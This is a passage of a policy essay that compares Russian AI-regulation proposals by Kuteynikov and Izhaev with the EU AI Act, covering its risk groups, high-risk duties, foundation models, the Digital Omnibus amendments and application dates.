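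Open Systems reports in *Putin Has Signed the Basic Law on Regulating AI* (2026) that the law's stated principles include human rights and freedoms, technological independence and traditional values. These principles are less concrete than the logs, audits and published information discussed in the book. According to www1.ru, the June version left liability, among other subjects, to later acts, so for now victims presumably have to rely on the existing Civil Code. The new law does more for developers, because it allows them to train Russian models on publicly available material without infringing copyright. The book's authors, however, had anonymised personal data in mind, which is a different matter.

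Much now depends on the government. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that by-laws would supply the specific rules to save time. On 27 November 2026, Vedomosti's *The Digital Ministry Has Drawn Up Rules for AI Development* (2026) reported that the ministry had written a package of documents on large models with IT industry specialists. The draft by-laws were open for public discussion, according to Life.ru's *The Digital Ministry Has Set Requirements for AI Models* (2026). The authors' objection that Chinese law leaves the state too much room also applies here to some extent, because the digital ministry is the responsible body and can decide much without going back to parliament.

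### The case for a lighter law

There is good reason to keep an AI law this thin. The 2022 book covers only AI built for particular tasks, but by 2023 two of its authors had to address general-purpose models as well. A detailed Russian statute passed in 2022 might have needed rewriting almost immediately.

Kuteynikov and colleagues describe Russian policy at the time as non-interference until at least 2025, while the state gathered experience from experimental legal regimes. In these trials, companies can test a product, such as a driverless taxi or a delivery drone, under relaxed rules. This is a sensible way to learn before legislating, but it started slowly. When the authors wrote, more than 70 applicants had come forward and three proposals had received a positive assessment.

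The Everalbum settlement is probably the best evidence that existing laws can be enough. But the American model depends on agencies willing to enforce those laws and courts that will sometimes rule against powerful institutions. If Russian courts do always side with the state on facial recognition, Russia can't copy the American approach just by passing fewer laws. Waiting a few years to regulate chatbot companies may do little harm, but waiting is harder to defend for facial recognition cameras, which were already running in 13 regions when the authors asked for a temporary ban.

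## Sorting AI systems by risk: the analysis of the EU AI Act

Kuteynikov and colleagues recommended the EU's risk-based approach for Russia despite having doubts about it. In their 2022 article, they wrote that the draft Act would protect people in every sector, but they thought that slowing the industry down could leave people worse off, at least economically. Companies would also still have to follow the GDPR, so the EU might regulate the same conduct twice.

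The worry about slowing the industry has proved fairly accurate. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". The lawmakers blame late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking products, so they are criticising the EU's preparation more than sorting by risk.

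The Omnibus also deals with double regulation, though mostly where the Act overlaps with product safety law. If a product law already protects people equally well, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements for that product. Companies still have to follow the GDPR, which may be a good thing. Leufer and Hidvegi argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act protects human rights poorly because it moves away from the GDPR's focus on rights. People treated badly by a supposedly low-risk program can at least still rely on the GDPR.

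### What counts as an AI system

The 2022 book considers four ways to define AI, taken from a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. These define AI as a system that thinks like a human, acts like a human, thinks rationally or acts rationally. Kuteynikov and colleagues prefer the last, because the law deals with actions and because anyone can measure how well a system does its task. For example, a driverless car acts rationally if it gets its passenger from A to B in a way that the passenger and other road users find acceptable. But the definition that Kuteynikov and colleagues proposed for Russian law is based on self-learning and autonomy.

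If a statute defines AI as self-learning, a company could argue that its program isn't AI because it stopped learning before anyone used it, as many programs do. The adopted Act avoids this problem because, under its definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

Izhaev and Kuteynikov seem to have moved closer to the EU's definition of an AI system. In 2023 they listed self-learning as one of several attributes. Their next article, *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability* (Izhaev and Kuteynikov, 2024), leaves it out of the working definition and defines an AI system by its predictions, recommendations and decisions, much as the EU does.

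### The four groups

In *Legal Issues in the Digital Age*, Kuteynikov and Izhaev describe four groups of AI systems, using the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023:

- Prohibited systems include those that score people's social behaviour and treat them unfairly as a result, and those that identify passers-by in real time from their faces or other bodily features.
- High-risk systems include many of those in education, critical infrastructure and biometrics. Their providers must manage risks, test the data, keep documents and logs, and let a human control the system.
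- Limited-risk systems include chatbots and programs that make deepfakes. People have to know that they are dealing with AI.
- Low-risk systems have no special duties, though their developers can follow voluntary codes of conduct.

The European Commission (2026) still counts four risk categories in its guidelines on transparency. But the adopted Act restricts the police less than the Parliament's text did. It lets them identify people in real time for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime.

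The 2022 article said that the prohibited group caused no disputes, but a year later Kuteynikov and Izhaev had found a problem with this group. The draft didn't define "subliminal", although it banned systems that influence people subliminally or deliberately manipulate them, if the person then makes an uninformed decision and suffers or causes substantial harm. Their example is a pair of smart glasses that openly shows pictures and plays music while secretly reading the wearer's emotions from eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity. They think it would be hard to prove that the glasses used a subliminal technique and that it significantly changed the wearer's behaviour.

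The example doesn't quite fit, because secretly reading someone's emotions doesn't yet influence them. The hidden influence would start when the glasses used the readings to choose what to show. The missing definition also matters less than the paper suggests, since an authority could often rely on the ban on deliberate manipulation instead. The adopted Act still doesn't define the term.

The newest bans are much closer to the clear criteria that Kuteynikov and Izhaev asked for. The Omnibus bans two more practices from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They concern AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The preamble specifies which body parts count and excludes cartoonish depictions. A general image generator can also fall under the ban if such images are a foreseeable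 and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. Kuteynikov and Izhaev had warned that changing technology would force frequent revisions of the risk groups, and the list of bans had to be revised within two years.

### The short high-risk list and who checks it

The Act uses two lists to define high-risk systems, one of EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, and one of eight areas of use. In the June 2023 text, a system in one of those areas was high-risk only if it also posed a significant threat to life, safety or fundamental rights. Kuteynikov and Izhaev welcome this as a major step towards lighter rules for business.

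They don't discuss who should decide whether a threat is significant. Under the adopted Act, the provider decides first. It knows the system best but also has the strongest incentive to underrate the risk. The provider must document its assessment, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus keeps these duties but simplifies the registration.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. In most cases the provider does this itself, which the Act calls internal control. Otherwise an outside organisation, or notified body, examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. Kuteynikov and Izhaev expect outside checks to be fairly rare, but think some providers will volunteer for one so that a "public agency" guarantees their product's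 safety. That term makes the check sound more official than it is, since many notified bodies are private companies and the provider pays them.

The 2023 paper also reports on research into how audits work. Jakob Mökander and colleagues studied an ethics audit of AI at the drug company AstraZeneca and found that the main difficulties were ordinary management problems. For large language models, Mökander's group proposed separate audits of the company's management, the model and each application. Separate audits are hard under internal control if the company selling the application doesn't own the model.

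Most of these checks are still some way off. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) was to apply in stages until August 2027. The Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review and Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* explain. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The main dates are now:

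| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply and enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk systems inside products |

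Both the EU and the two lawyers prefer to leave the details to technical standards. The delay shows a weakness in this approach, because companies can't easily comply with a general rule while the standards are late.

### Why risk groups are not enough

The Commission's 2021 draft suited companies that build an AI system for a known purpose and then sell it. Foundation models often don't fit this pattern. Kuteynikov and Izhaev point out that private companies own the most powerful ones and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to the model. The customer can build a product on the model but can't see its full code or training data, or correct the model itself. If the law places duties only on whoever puts the finished product on the market, it doesn't cover the company that could fix many of the product's faults.

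The EU institutions disagreed about how to regulate general-purpose AI systems and foundation models. The Commission's text had no additional rules for them, while the Council's text added requirements for general-purpose AI systems. The Parliament wanted separate duties for foundation models, such as reducing possible harm, using checked data and keeping technical documents for at least ten years. Kuteynikov and Izhaev think companies could meet most or all of the draft's requirements. They cite a Stanford study in which the leading foundation models' compliance ranged from 25% to 75%. The study isn't very strong support for their view, since even the best model fell well short of full compliance.

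Izhaev and Kuteynikov give better evidence for their main argument in the 2024 article. They cite interviews with 27 AI engineers and academics, who often thought that following their organisation's guidelines on responsible AI was someone else's job. The sample is small and mostly North American and European, but the result is easy to believe, and the problem is probably worse when several companies work on a product in turn.

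Their remedy is to vary the duties by risk, life-cycle stage (development, deployment and use) and the system's autonomy. Some systems would need an external audit and others only an internal check. Some would have to be tested in a regulatory sandbox, under official supervision, before release. The two lawyers included autonomy because they expected foundation models to lead to autonomous agents that act for people, including in ways that have legal effects. A footnote mentions a 2022 Chinese white paper that had already proposed combining three levels of autonomy with three levels of risk.

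Kuteynikov and Izhaev don't say how many levels of autonomy they want or which duties apply to each combination of risk group, stage and level of autonomy. This is a serious gap because a company would need to know which combinations apply to it. Even three levels of autonomy, with four risk groups and three stages, would give 36 combinations.

### An illustration: grading exams

Suppose a small company sells schools a tool that grades exam essays. The tool runs on another company's language model, which the seller accesses through an API, and gives unfairly low marks to pupils who write in a regional dialect.

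Of the four risk groups, the tool probably belongs in the high-risk one because it is for education. The seller would have to manage the risks, test the data, keep logs and let a teacher overrule the tool. The seller would then check its own compliance. It could discover the unfair marks by testing the tool on essays, but it couldn't look for the cause in training data it has never seen. The model company would have no specific duties under the Commission's 2021 text.

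The three-way scheme would also cover the company that develops the model. The 2023 paper has no worked example, so the details here are guesses. During development, the model company would test its model and document the training data. Before deployment, the seller would test the grading, perhaps with an outside auditor. Once the tool was in use, schools would have to let pupils challenge their marks. A tool that only suggests marks to a teacher might need just an internal check, while one that issues final marks might need the outside audit.

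This is a better result for the pupils, mainly because the duty to examine the model falls on someone who can do it. The distinction by autonomy is less convincing, because a tired teacher with 200 essays may approve every suggested mark, and then the supposedly less autonomous tool determines the grades.

The adopted Act gets a similar result more simply. It treats selling access through an API as one way of placing a model on the market, so the model company has duties, including telling companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. The grading tool's seller remains responsible for the tool and can check its own compliance. A program that only checks afterwards whether a teacher has marked consistently can fall outside the high-risk group, so the human's role matters to some extent.

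Market placement can work as the trigger for duties if it covers models as well as finished products. Deciding how companies should divide these duties is harder. In December 2025 the Commission was planning guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The high-risk duties will not protect pupils until December 2027.

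### Thresholds and licences

Kuteynikov and Izhaev reject a rival scheme from The Future Society, a research organisation. It has three groups: generative AI systems (more than 400 providers), foundation models (about 14) and the most advanced "frontier" models (about 10). The strictest requirements, including external audits, apply to the last group. The two lawyers object that the scheme has too few groups and relies too much on current technology.

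Izhaev and Kuteynikov's objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their own proposal, which calls for stricter rules for "frontier" systems without saying how to recognise one. A year later they used only three risk groups themselves, proposing that developers pay for harm from unacceptable-risk and high-risk systems regardless of fault, and that ordinary fault-based liability cover low-risk systems. They say three groups are enough for that purpose and leave a full classification, which would consider autonomy and field of use, to a separate study.

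The adopted Act does set a numerical threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). This threshold can become outdated as easily as Russia's threshold of a billion parameters, but the Commission can change it and can also designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Ebers argues more generally in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that important provisions of the Act aren't truly risk-based, but thinks the EU can fix this with the tools already in the Act.

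The 2023 paper is also somewhat inconsistent about how strict the law should be. Kuteynikov and Izhaev praise the short high-risk list and internal control as helpful to business, but then say that some of the most powerful systems and foundation models may eventually need external audits and licences. A legislator could combine these positions by strictly regulating a small number of systems, but the high-risk list mostly sorts systems by use, while a licence for powerful models would apply regardless of use.

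To justify that, the authors would need to explain why a model's capabilities alone are dangerous enough. They mention leaks and misuse, but only when discussing open licences. Their 2024 article instead treats foundation models as low-risk by default and as high-risk only when someone uses them in a high-risk product.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a licence to release the model. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is closer to the external audit in the 2023 paper, though it isn't a routine check before release.

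### Training data, researchers and open models

Kuteynikov and Izhaev want people to be able to refuse to have their data or property used to train AI. They note that some companies had already offered this voluntarily. Stability AI accepted requests from creators to remove their work from its datasets, and OpenAI announced that it wouldn't collect data labeled "Do Not Train".

They overlook a partial right that already existed. Since 2019, EU copyright law has let rights holders opt out of most automated analysis of their works. The adopted Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of the training content. These rules help a novelist more than someone whose private messages ended up in a dataset, who would have to rely on the GDPR. A refusal also works best before training, because removing one person's data from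 a finished model is difficult.

Their proposal on research access has had less success. It would require companies to give scholars access to AI systems and foundation models so that independent experts could look for dangers early. The adopted Act allows the Commission and its appointed experts access, but gives outside researchers no general right to it.

The two lawyers suggest varying the duties for openly licensed models by how a model is developed and used and by its supplier's market position. They also like the idea of staged release, under which suppliers could not distribute the most advanced models openly. This conflicts a little with their wish for research access, because open models are the easiest for outsiders to study. The adopted Act is more permissive. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, and it doesn't ban open release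 even for those that do.

### Autonomous agents

Kuteynikov and Izhaev correctly expected agents to become a problem for regulators, and EU guidance now covers them, though not in much depth. The Commission has confirmed that agents can count as AI systems even though the Act doesn't define "AI agent", according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Commission's final transparency guidelines also mention agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*.

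The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* comes closest to the 2023 paper. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether the model poses systemic risk. Autonomy therefore affects how the EU classifies models, although the Act has no scale of autonomy for AI systems in general. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

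The Act also doesn't govern contracts, so it doesn't settle whether an agent's unauthorised sale is valid. That question was the reason the 2022 book proposed a register.
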